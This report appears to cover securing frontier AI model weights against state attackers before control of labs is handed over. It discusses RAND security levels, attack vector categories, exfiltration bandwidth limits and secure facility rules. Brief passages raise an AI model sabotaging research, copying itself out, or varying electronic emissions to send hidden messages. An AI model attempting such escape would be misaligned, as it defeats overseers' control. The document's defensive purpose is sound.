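# Securing frontier AI labs against state attackers before control of them is transferred

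## Model weights, control and what a handover changes

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They mostly decide for themselves which models to train, who may use them and how well to guard them, but in 2026 quite a few people want that to change. President Trump said in June that the federal government might take equity stakes in leading AI companies, as Tech Times reported in *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Ackerman (2026) argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that the state should take them over outright. Others firmly oppose government control, including the R Street Institute in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Researchers have also proposed joint projects between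 governments and companies, some of them international.

Any of these changes would put somebody new in charge of something that foreign intelligence services want to steal. Working out how strong the defences must be before the handover takes some background on what there is to steal and what being "in charge" means.

### What a thief would take

A large language model consists of a fixed structure, called the architecture, and a very long list of numbers that fill it, called the weights. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them, over months and across thousands of chips, until the model does well at its tasks. Everything the model can do afterwards, from writing code to planning a cyberattack, depends on its weights. An operator can run the model by loading the weights onto suitable chips, without the training data or any help from the developer.

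A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on an ordinary external drive, and a one-gigabit office connection could transfer it in about four and a half hours. The research organisation RAND (2024) also puts frontier models in the terabytes, and it considers this size an advantage for the defender, since such a large transfer is easier to spot or block than the theft of a short document.

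Creating the weights file costs vastly more than copying it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected single training runs to reach billions of dollars and then tens of billions if the trend held. A thief avoids spending on chips, data and years of research into better training methods. By RAND's account, the thief then needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. Many engineers have to know the architecture anyway, and a skilled thief might work it out from the weights. The computing power cost less than half a cent for roughly 750 words of text in 2024.

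Open-weight models, whose developers deliberately publish the weights, show that someone who has a model's weights needs little else to use it. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* describes a market in which any company with servers can offer such a model to its customers, and users can adapt it to their needs.

Nobody can undo the theft of a model's weights. The lab still has its own copy, so it may discover the theft late or never. The stolen copy runs without contacting the lab's servers, so the lab can't disable it or protect it with server-based measures such as filters, account bans and monitoring of user requests. Guardrails inside the model offer little protection either. In *Locked Down*, an August 2026 essay on state control of AI, Leicht points out that people who hold the weights can remove the guardrails with further training.

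RAND counted one case by 2024, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Its examples are models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Those leaks were public, but a state that stole weights would presumably keep the theft secret. A stolen copy loses some value as newer models overtake it, but it keeps every ability it had when it was stolen.

### Authority, custody and operation

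"Control" of a model covers several things that different institutions can hold. Legal authority is the right to decide how the model is trained, run and shared. Custody is physical and technical possession of the weights and the machines that hold them. Operation is the daily work of the staff who train the model, keep it running, fix its faults and watch for intruders. A transfer of control, or handover, passes the power to decide from one institution to another. Custody and operation may move with that power, stay where they were, or be split between the two institutions.

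A government that bought shares in a lab would get some influence over its decisions without moving any files. Regulation can give a government authority without shares. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested at the end of November 2026 that the government should have the power to block training runs or releases, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. Under that arrangement, the company would keep its weights and staff.

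Governments already accept such splits at sites far more sensitive than an AI lab's office. Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, works for a federal agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration. A contractor, Triad National Security, manages the site for the agency.

### Orders to a lab left in place

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, traced it to the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off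 for all customers, although it disputed the government's grounds, which it understood to be a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards.

The order did not move any weights or open a new site, but it did affect operations, because a lab that must shut out its foreign employees may lose people who run or protect the model. Relations between the government and Anthropic were already bad. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* reports that the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses, and that Anthropic had responded with two lawsuits. A government and a lab in such a conflict will probably find it hard to share intelligence about attackers.

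Standing oversight would add more exposure than a single order does. Amodei's proposals include evaluators working inside the labs, each of whom would be another person with access. Belfield expects official safety testers to need structured access to models and "perhaps the weights themselves", at which point a regulator starts to take custody of them. Leicht thinks this shift is well under way, with officials asking for a say in security decisions and labs agreeing before any statute requires it. He describes the result as nearly a "public-private partnership in all but name".

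### A copy at a government site

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases. The briefcases held the weights of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, for installation on the Venado supercomputer. Keating (2026) recounts this in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, a Vox article that van der Weij quotes at length.

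Carrying the weights by hand kept them off any network during the journey, but there were now two copies to attack. OpenAI still had its own, so a thief could try whichever was less well defended. Researchers from three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) share Venado. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* puts the number of scientists across all the national laboratories at about 15,000, and presumably only a fraction of them ever log in to this machine. Most of those who do will only put questions to the model. RAND notes that few uses of a model require free access to read the weights, so an interface that resists copying can keep many users away from the file. The administrators who installed the model are a much smaller group, but misjudging them would be more dangerous.

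It is unclear when Venado moved to a secure network. In Keating's account, the machine served a wide range of science at first and moved only in August, which would leave the weights outside that network for about three months. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said on 28 August that Venado had moved to a classified network "earlier this year" and was now running o3, which could mean a shorter gap or none. Either way, the move cut off a number of research projects.

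Placing a copy of OpenAI's model at Los Alamos probably helped the defender in one respect, though only for that copy. RAND lists the need to stay online for customers as a main obstacle to isolating commercial models, and a weapons laboratory has no such customers. The handover was also narrow, since the laboratory gained custody of one model and a say in its use, while OpenAI kept the power to train the next one.

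### A joint project that moves people and machines

Nobody has yet carried out the most ambitious kind of handover, so the only evidence is from proposals. Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and the companies form a partnership to gather frontier training runs at facilities with extensive security controls. The partners would agree on a pilot, run it, invest more, and then absorb the remaining frontier projects. He argues that this could be safer and more legitimate than a project run by a large technology company or a single state. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) discusses a national version, with checks modelled on the nuclear chain of command so that no one person or group can use the technology alone.

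Such a project might well end with fewer sites to defend than the separate labs have now, but the number rises during the transition because the old sites keep their weights and staff until the new ones work. Each company that joins later brings another round of moves. The new sites would also be enormous. Belfield estimates that a leading training run in 2030 could need five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people, and a building project of that size brings in hundreds of contractors and equipment makers. The people who move also carry secrets with them. RAND observes that a model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember.

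*America's Superintelligence Project* argues for moving quickly because it considers China's laboratories serious rivals even without espionage. The people running the transfer would therefore be under pressure to hurry when the weights were most spread out, which would make the weights harder to protect.

### What each arrangement adds

| | Orders to a lab left in place | Copy at Los Alamos | Joint project, inferred from Belfield's plan |
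|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | None, unless official testers receive one | One more, with OpenAI's own still in place | Duplicates at old and new sites during the move |
| Sites | None | One government laboratory | New training sites, perhaps in several countries |
| People with access | Fewer at first; evaluators later | Venado's administrators; users from three laboratories | Staff of several companies and governments |
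| Network connections | None at first; perhaps a channel for testers | Links for users of a shared machine | Links between old sites, new sites and partners |
| Suppliers | None | Those who build and maintain Venado | Builders, power companies, chip and equipment makers |
| Responsibility for security | Stays with the lab, which now takes orders from outside | Divided by copy; open to doubt in transit and installation | Open to doubt until the new body takes over each site |

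Responsibility is the easiest of these to overlook because it doesn't appear on a network diagram. Suppose an administrator notices a strange login on a machine that is due to change hands in six weeks. The lab's security team may expect the new owner to replace its systems, and may have started looking for other jobs. The new owner's team may not yet have the passwords, the clearances or the legal right to inspect the machine. Somebody has to be able to shut it down that night, and a written agreement can settle who. There may have been such an agreement for the Los Alamos transfer, but none appears in the public accounts.

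### Announcement and execution

Announcing a handover makes it known that control will pass, and executing it transfers authority, custody or operation. The time between the two varies widely. Anthropic received the June order and disabled the models on the same day, leaving almost no gap. A joint project could take years to go from announcement to execution, and Belfield allows that institutions of the kind he describes may take decades to build.

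Los Alamos is an intermediate case, in which adversaries had some advance notice. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported the plan on 30 January 2025, three to four months before the briefcases carrying the model weights arrived. By then the public knew which family of models would be installed and on which machine. Los Alamos National Laboratory had also said that the machine, Venado, would move to a classified network. Any foreign intelligence service that read the news could start preparing. When a president talks informally about taking stakes in named companies, the remarks may have a similar effect, because both the companies' staff and their adversaries hear them.

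State-actor security here means protection against a leading state's top-priority operations, the highest of five security levels that RAND has defined. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* relays a December 2026 Financial Times report that places OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third level. Reuters could not verify that claim, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, told the Financial Times that stronger protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks and limiting staff access, which could slow the development of models. Both waiting for better security and going ahead without it therefore have drawbacks. The central question is whether the lab and the receiver must reach state-actor security before anyone announces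 a handover, only before they execute it, or before neither.

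## What security against state actors means

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report behind the earlier figures on weight theft, proposed the five security levels that most discussions of AI security now use. The levels run from protection against amateurs at level 1 to protection against state actors at level 5. The evidence is thinner for the higher levels, which matter most for a handover.

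### How RAND built the scale

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts (31, according to the report's conclusion). Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six worked on information security for governments, six came from the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier organisations, and two specialised in insider threats. The largest group therefore came from the companies that would have to pay for better security. This may not have made the results much more lenient, since security staff often want to spend more than their employers do.

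The team first sorted attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and existing access behind them. It then listed 38 attack vectors, meaning ways for a thief to get closer to the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
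- attacks specific to AI
- nontrivial access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and the placing of agents in jobs

The team listed an attack vector if they had found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts knew of cases that had never become public.

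The team then scored the feasibility of each vector for each class of attacker from 1 (low) to 5 (high). For example, according to the press release for the report (RAND, 2024), an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that a model runs on, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance. The team scored these chances as 1 and 5, so each score probably covers a range of about 20 percentage points.

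RAND asked experts about a single operation against an average tech company with only basic (SL1) security, and counted any attack that brought the thief closer to the weights as a success. The scores are therefore not the odds of stealing a frontier model. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors. The published scores are a rounded "center of mass" of their opinions, and the team overruled experts who called an attack infeasible when there were known cases of it.

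The last step was to turn scores into levels of defence. A measure against a given vector belongs in the lowest level whose matching attackers score above 1. Armed break-ins, for example, score 1 for OC1 to OC3, 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5, so defences against them are needed from SL4 upwards. The rule is quite lenient, because a score of 1 can still mean a chance of nearly one in five. The team then adjusted the lists over several rounds of consultation, so the experts' general sense of what is enough also shaped them.

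### Five classes of attack and five levels of defence

| Class of operation | People and time | Budget | What the attackers start with | Matching level of defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2, professional opportunist | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools, no access to the target | SL2: can likely thwart most such efforts |
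| OC3, crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure without access; or an insider's access | SL3: can likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
| OC4, standard operation of a leading cyber institution | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications | SL4: can likely thwart most such operations |
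| OC5, top-priority operation of a top cyber institution | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most such operations |

The budgets cover only the operation itself. A state can reuse tools and access it has already paid for at little extra cost, so RAND warns that the full price of an attack is a poor guide to what a state would have to spend on it.

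Attackers in each class can also do everything that those in lower classes can. An employee who steals weights without outside help falls under OC3. If a foreign intelligence service recruits the same employee, the lab faces an attacker with both the employee's access and the service's resources, which SL3 does not cover.

The classes describe operations rather than countries. China could run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another, so "secure against China" means little without specifying how much China wants the target. Similarly, a security level describes a system rather than a company, since a lab could protect its training cluster very well and still lose the weights from a forgotten research machine. RAND considered five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public access through an interface, and installation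 at a separate organisation that runs the model itself. The copy of o3 at Los Alamos is an example of the last setting.

### The step from criminals to states

SL3 is demanding by commercial standards. The lab has to keep its weights in a few central places, let authorised people reach them only through software that makes copying difficult, watch for insider threats and maintain two independent layers of security. At SL4, RAND asks for four layers and no reliance on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. The security team also needs direct experience with intelligence agencies.

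The scores suggest why SL3 isn't enough against a state. Nevo and colleagues rate at least six attack vectors two points more feasible for OC4 than for OC3, including eavesdropping, placing a candidate in a job, and direct access to large stocks of software flaws that the makers don't yet know about. The score for stealing additional, less secure copies rises from 3 to 5, which is a concern for a joint project with duplicates at its old and new sites.

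Some attack vectors are feasible only for states. The report gives their number as eight in its main text and about a dozen in its summary, while its table of scores contains at least nine. The exact number hardly matters, but the discrepancy shows that these are rough estimates.

A leading state can attack a lab at this level without making it a priority. RAND thinks the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and it cites a Washington Post report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. A foreign service with that capacity can include a frontier lab among its many targets without knowing what it will get. Any lab with a model that a foreign state wants should therefore expect such operations, whether or not its ownership is about to change. Gupta quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, who puts SL3 "well below" what a lab needs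 against a state like China. SL4 looks like the minimum for a lab whose ownership isn't changing.

### Why a handover calls for SL5

An OC5 operation has up to 100 times the budget of an OC4 operation and runs for years. At least half of the 38 vectors get the top score for OC5, roughly twice as many as for OC4. The largest increases are in attacks that involve buildings and people. The score for armed break-ins rises from 2 to 4, as does the score for digital access to air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. Evading physical access controls, placing a candidate in a job and using leverage over the organisation each rise from 3 to 5. A lab that reached SL4 mainly by improving its software would be badly exposed to an OC5 operation.

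States run only a handful of these operations, so the risk to a lab depends on whether it is one of the few targets they choose. States probably have enough hackers to run more. RAND cites a statement by Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and an operation with 1,000 people would occupy less than 1% of them. The scarcer resources are specialists who are years ahead of public knowledge and secret methods that may stop working once a defender notices them. A state will save those for targets that justify the loss.

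The handover of a whole frontier lab would make it a much better candidate for a high-priority attack by a rival state. By taking control, the government would signal that it considers the lab's models a matter of national power, and rivals would probably draw the same conclusion. They might also expect the new owner to cut off any access they have through customers, business partners or insiders. And they would know that the lab's defences might be in disarray for a while and much stronger afterwards. These are all reasons to mount a large operation and start it early. A defender that stops at SL4 is relying on no rival giving the lab such high priority, even though the handover gives rivals reasons to do so.

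So a lab whose training programme is about to pass to a government or a joint project needs SL5. Other transfers may not. OpenAI's customers could already use o3 when its weights arrived at Los Alamos in briefcases, and the weights alone were hardly worth a billion dollars to a thief. Minority shareholdings and orders to a lab left in place are harder to judge, because rivals can still infer from them that the government now regards the lab as a strategic asset.

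The argument depends on frontier models being among the few things a rival state wants most, along with its adversary's war plans and submarine locations. Someone who expects frontier models to remain commercial products, with good substitutes appearing a few months later, could reasonably settle for SL4. But if you think the next model may decide a military contest, you will probably believe that the labs are already among a rival state's top targets, and therefore that they need SL5 with or without a handover.

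### What "likely to thwart" leaves open

The wording of the levels gets weaker towards the top. A system at SL4 can "likely" thwart "most" operations in its class. At SL5, RAND asks only that someone could plausibly claim the same. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also uses the word "plausibly". The hedged wording is probably honest, since nobody has tested a finished SL5 system against the attackers it is meant to stop, but it gives a government no figure for the risk it would be taking on.

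RAND doesn't attach a probability to "likely", or a period of time. It does point out, in explaining its scores, that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that each operation succeeds with probability p and that the outcomes don't affect one another. A single operation fails with probability 1 − p, and n operations all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

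1 − (1 − p)^n

If a system stops 95% of operations, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

| Share of operations that the system stops | Chance of a breach after 3 attacks | After 20 attacks | After 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 49% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | 14% | 64% | 99% |
| 99% | 3% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.5% | 1.5% | 10% | 39% |

Twenty attacks is plausible for OC4 operations, since several states can each run more than 100 a year across all their targets. It is too many for OC5. If a state runs only a handful of top-priority operations in total, a lab might face one or perhaps three, depending on how many rivals are interested. The SL5 definition also allows more failures, because a system that stops 60% of top-priority operations stops "most" of them. Two such operations would have a 64% chance of causing at least one breach.

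The formula also assumes that the attacks are independent, which they rarely are. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the system has a hidden flaw that every attacker would find, and that it is otherwise secure. Then 20 attacks have the same 5% chance of success as one, because they all succeed or all fail. If the attacker learns from every failure, p rises during the campaign, and the chance that at least one attack succeeds ends up above 64%. The defender may learn too, if it notices the failed attempts. So 64% illustrates how quickly small risks add up, but a real lab's figure could be well above or below it.

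Independence also matters for the layers of defence. If each layer stopped half of the attacks that reached it, the two layers at SL3 would let through 25%, the four at SL4 about 6%, and the eight at SL5 about 0.4%. These figures assume that the layers fail independently, but a single bribed administrator might be able to let an attacker through several of them.

A participant in an online forum debate on AI security offered a more usable definition, under which a lab is secure against states if one of the three cyberattacks that China prioritised most in a given year would have an 80–90% probability of failing to steal the weights over two years. This specifies an attacker, a period and an acceptable risk. It also shows how large that risk is, since a 10–20% chance of losing the weights is a lot to accept for something this valuable.

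If the two-year effort consisted of 20 independent attempts, the defence would have to stop 98.9–99.5% of them to meet this definition. Two rival states, each making such an effort, would raise the chance of a theft to 19–36%. With one attacker and the same risk in every two-year period, the chance over six years would be 27–49%. The longer period matters because a joint project would have to protect each new model as it arrived, even though few people would care about the theft of a six-year-old model.

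Another participant in the debate, who had worked in security, thought that no measures could protect a file in use this well, and that organisations would refuse the necessary isolation anyway. Nobody can settle the dispute by experiment, because that would take dozens of billion-dollar attacks on the same site. Even so, a transfer agreement that specified a probability and a period would be easier to argue about than one that specified only "SL5", and the two sides would at least know how much risk they had agreed to.

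### What the scale can't tell a government

The experts disagreed most about the most capable attackers, who matter most here. RAND found that they largely agreed on the abilities of OC1 to OC3 attackers and on the measures for SL1 and SL2. But some thought that the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others said that no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation. Some also wanted to cut access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

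*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, reports a similar division. Experts from the intelligence world mostly considered advanced physical protection essential, while some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that it was necessary or worth the money. The intelligence experts may have seen more attacks. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so an estimate of the threat based on public cases would be too low. That is a good reason to lean towards the more worried view, although outsiders can't check the evidence.

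The scale also covers too little for anyone planning a handover, because RAND studied only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It left out attacks that alter a model or make it unavailable, as well as the theft of training data and source code. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, which draws on an interview with two of the report's authors, describes how someone could disrupt a factory by manipulating a model's weights without stealing them. A government that takes over a model needs to know that it is getting the model the lab trained, and a site could fully meet the SL5 definition without providing that assurance.

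Research ideas also fall outside the scale, and they may be worth more than any single model, because a thief with the chips and engineers to use a stolen training method can improve every model it builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Drawing on 20 experts, they identified 44 attack vectors and defined five separate levels for protecting such ideas. A lab could be at level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to leak in a casual conversation, even if the weights stay secure. Like the earlier scale, the newer one covers only secrecy, not sabotage or tampering.

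Most of the analysis of state attackers assumes that a foreign country is trying to copy the weights in secret. RAND warns that an organisation will find its weights much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations. For an international project, this could rule out some locations. The same building with the same equipment would offer less protection in a country whose government might pressure the staff or send in the police. The warning also applies to a lab resisting a takeover by its own government, since the security levels offer little guidance on keeping that government out.

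The scores date from 2024, and RAND expected some of them to change substantially. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources. The classes are measured in human effort, with OC4 comparable to 100 people working for a year. If AI agents can do much of that work, a criminal group of ten might mount an OC4 operation. The definitions would still hold, but their examples would be out of date, and a lab that chose SL3 because it feared only criminals would have chosen too low a level.

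RAND's lists of measures estimate the minimum for each security level. RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a lab could complete one and still be easy to steal from. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes a more formal, standardised framework for the middle of the scale, with 262 controls against 31 highly feasible attack vectors, which a lab could introduce within six to twelve months. In a study of nuclear, chemical and health-care regulation, RAND concluded that a working regime also needs capable leadership, checks on compliance and means of enforcement. A government that wrote "SL5" into a transfer agreement would therefore have to decide who inspects the sites, and whether a failed inspection stops the handover.

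## The buildings, networks and chips the highest level requires

Inspectors need detailed requirements to decide whether a site is ready to receive a model. The most detailed design so far is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which the SL5 Task Force published as version 0.1 in March 2026. The task force is a non-profit that brings together security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre operators. It wants labs to be able to switch on SL5 protection within a few years. The draft covers only the measures that need long preparation, and adds them to SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Senior security officers at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, though contributors don't necessarily endorse the result.

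The draft standard plans for RAND's OC5 attacker, the 1,000-person, billion-dollar operation that runs for years. But the draft protects more than RAND's scale does. Besides the weights, it covers research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model, the data that goes into a model and the answers that come out. It aims to prevent tampering and disruption as well as theft.

Each lab decides which of its models need this protection, and the draft calls these "covered models". It mainly addresses labs close to automating their own AI research, where a model may be worth more for internal use than for sale to customers. The draft treats a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as another kind of insider, although version 0.1 has no measures aimed specifically at that threat.

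### One isolated network inside another

The outer layer of the design is a network with no connection to the internet or anything else outside it. Training, research and internal use of the models all happen on this network. It can span several sites, including ordinary research offices, joined by encrypted links, but each site has to meet all the SL5 requirements.

This network contains the weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks, each within a single physical facility. An enclave holds only the systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those that train the model, run it or let researchers study its internals. It runs only code that the lab has already tested and cryptographically signed, so researchers can't experiment interactively there. The rules are looser in the outer network, where AI models may write and run their own experiments on confined machines.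 Adopting this design would change researchers' daily work, and during a handover they would have to learn the new routine while adjusting to a new employer or overseer.

The design also prevents a lab from selling access to a covered model over the internet, because the outer network has no publicly accessible parts. A government that took over a lab with millions of customers would have to choose which models to cover, and could leave the older ones in ordinary data centres. Keeping one copy of the newest model in an enclave and another on a commercial cloud would achieve very little, because a thief would target the cloud copy.

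### How slow the way out has to be

Some data has to leave an enclave, or nobody could use the model. The draft standard therefore puts a hardware limit on how fast data can flow out. Even attackers who have got inside, evaded every alarm and taken over the software can't send the model out faster than the hardware allows.

The time to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. With S as the size in bytes and B as the speed in bits per second:

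t = 8S / B

A trillion-weight model of 2 terabytes is 16 trillion bits. Copying it out takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit a second and about 185 days at 1 megabit a second. The table also includes a smaller file, because a thief might first compress each weight from 16 bits to four and accept a somewhat worse model. The last column assumes six bytes per word of plain text.

| Outgoing limit | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time to copy 0.5 terabytes | Text that can leave legitimately |
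|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | About 21 million words a second |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days | 11 hours | About 2.1 million words a second |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days | About 21,000 words a second |
| 0.1 megabits a second | 5.1 years | 1.3 years | About 2,100 words a second |

The draft gives no figure for the limit and lists the right threshold among its open questions. At 1 megabit a second, copying the full file would take 185 days. An OC5 operation can last several years, so that limit would not be enough by itself. It would probably work better with monitoring. A thief who used the whole connection for 185 days would crowd out the lab's own work, and somebody would presumably notice. Using no more than a tenth of the capacity would stretch the theft to about five years, and the model would be badly out of date by then.

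A tight bandwidth limit also restricts the lab. If each AI agent writes 50 words a second, a connection of 1 megabit a second can carry the output of about 400 agents, and a lab that automates its research may want many thousands. The draft suggests removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, adding up results inside, or moving systems that use a lot of data into the enclave. The last option, however, puts more software next to the weights.

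The limit protects only very large secrets. A one-megabyte document describing a new training method passes through a 1-megabit-per-second connection in eight seconds. The draft says small models pose a similar problem and that a lab would need other controls for them. If two enclaves hold the same weights, as the old and new sites do during a handover, a thief with access to both could take half the file from each and finish in 93 days. The limit is one of several barriers, because the thief would still have to get the data out of the outer network, which has no outside connection.

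### Moving the weights on purpose

The limit slows a lawful copy just as much as a theft. A lab that wanted to send its model to a government site over a 1-megabit connection would need half a year, during which the enclave could send nothing else. Raising the limit for the move would remove the protection when attackers would be watching most closely. The draft standard also forbids direct network connections between enclaves and requires any transfer above the limit to go by encrypted physical media. Armed guards used roughly this method when they brought o3 to Los Alamos in locked briefcases.

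Putting the draft's separate rules together, a move might go as follows:

1. The receiver finishes its own enclave, and the chips there prove cryptographically that they are genuine and run approved firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware.
2. At the old site, two authorised people approve the export. At least one of them belongs to the highest of the draft's staff tiers.
3. The lab encrypts the weights and writes them to drives.
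4. Couriers take the drives to the new site, while the key that unlocks them stays behind.
5. The lab checks the receiving chips again and releases the key to them.

Holding back the key is an inference from good practice. The draft specifies only encrypted media with "appropriate physical safeguards", and version 0.1 has no control for transporting media. The finished standard will build on existing government rules for classified systems, which presumably fill some of this gap. A government planning a transfer would still have to write the most delicate part of the procedure itself.

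Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Security Priorities* that designers of secure AI hardware must decide early who holds the encryption keys, because the choice has significant policy implications. In a handover, if the government receives the drives but the lab still has the only key, the government can't open the file on them. It gains real custody only when it receives the key, and it shares custody with the lab for as long as the lab keeps a key and a copy.

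If a handover moves the weights, the receiving site has to meet the standard before the drives arrive. A government that finished the shielding later would be storing a less secure copy of the model until then. A handover that changes only who gives the orders leaves the weights at the lab, so only the lab's site has to be secure enough to hold them. Officials who wanted to use the model directly would still need a room on the isolated network, built to the same rules.

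Nevo suggests that the US government first build small pilot sites that can run models but not train them from scratch. Besides testing the technology, these sites could serve as "emergency" secure facilities for a model that turns out to be critical only after its training. A pilot site could receive one finished model fairly quickly, but not a whole lab, because the lab would have nowhere to train its next model. For training, Nevo proposes full-scale secure data centres, which would cost tens of billions of dollars.

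### Rooms built for secrets

US intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive material in rooms governed by a directive called ICD 705. The draft standard adapts these rules for Red Zones, its term for all places with access to protected information. The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form one continuous barrier that also blocks sound. Windows are forbidden unless safety codes require them, in which case they must be shielded and unable to open. Pipes, cables and air ducts must not leave gaps, which takes much more work in a data centre with an enormous cooling system than in an office. People enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind an authorised person. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are not allowed inside.

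The shielding is needed because electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals and causes small changes in its power supply. A skilled eavesdropper can sometimes recover data from either one without touching the machine. Protection against this is called TEMPEST. The draft requires it for the whole Red Zone, plus shielded cabinets around the systems that process covered models. These cabinets must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. The draft also raises the concern that an advanced model might deliberately vary the machine's emissions to send messages out. It leaves open whether the cabinets need the full 100 decibels, and whether an enclave needs its own building, room or set of racks.

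Cables that carry an enclave's traffic out of the Red Zone must run through hardened, alarmed conduits even if the traffic is encrypted. The ordinary rules for classified rooms require such conduits only for unencrypted traffic.

The SL5 rules will be awkward to follow in a data centre because the machines keep breaking. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, reports that at the scale of AI data centres, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly. The rules require two people with the highest clearance to be present in a Red Zone at all times, and anyone else, including a supplier's technician, needs an escort. A site with thousands of racks would need either many escorts or repair staff with that clearance, and it may have fewer of both during a handover.

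The draft gives guards five minutes to respond to an alarm where protected material is out in the open, and 15 minutes where it is locked away. A data centre that runs around the clock presumably falls under the five-minute limit, so it would need guards on or very near the site. This is simple to arrange at a military base but harder at a leased building on an industrial estate.

The lab's own chief security officer or site manager can certify that a building meets the rules. The draft standard leaves open whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. In a handover it probably doesn't, because the receiver would be relying on the lab to check its own work. The receiver will also want more requirements than a lab worried only about theft, because it needs the site to resist sabotage and protect research ideas as well. The draft selects different ICD 705 rules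 depending on whether a site has these additional needs.

### Protecting weights while a chip uses them

Encryption protects weights on a drive or a cable, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. AI models run on accelerators, which are specialised chips such as graphics processors. An ordinary processor in the same server, called the host, controls them. In a conventional server, an attacker who takes over the host can usually read the data the accelerators are processing.

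The draft standard reverses this arrangement. The accelerator controls access to its own memory and shuts the host out, even if the host's administrator has full privileges. Data arrives at the accelerator encrypted. The accelerator blocks the host, decrypts the data, does the calculation, encrypts the result and only then lets the host back in. Data travelling between accelerators is also encrypted, so someone who taps a cable inside the rack can't read it. Each chip carries an identity key from the factory, which it uses to prove what it is and what firmware it runs. It accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer and runs only signed programs. Because the weights are unencrypted inside the chip during calculation, the chip also needs protection against someone who opens it up. It could respond to tampering by erasing the data.

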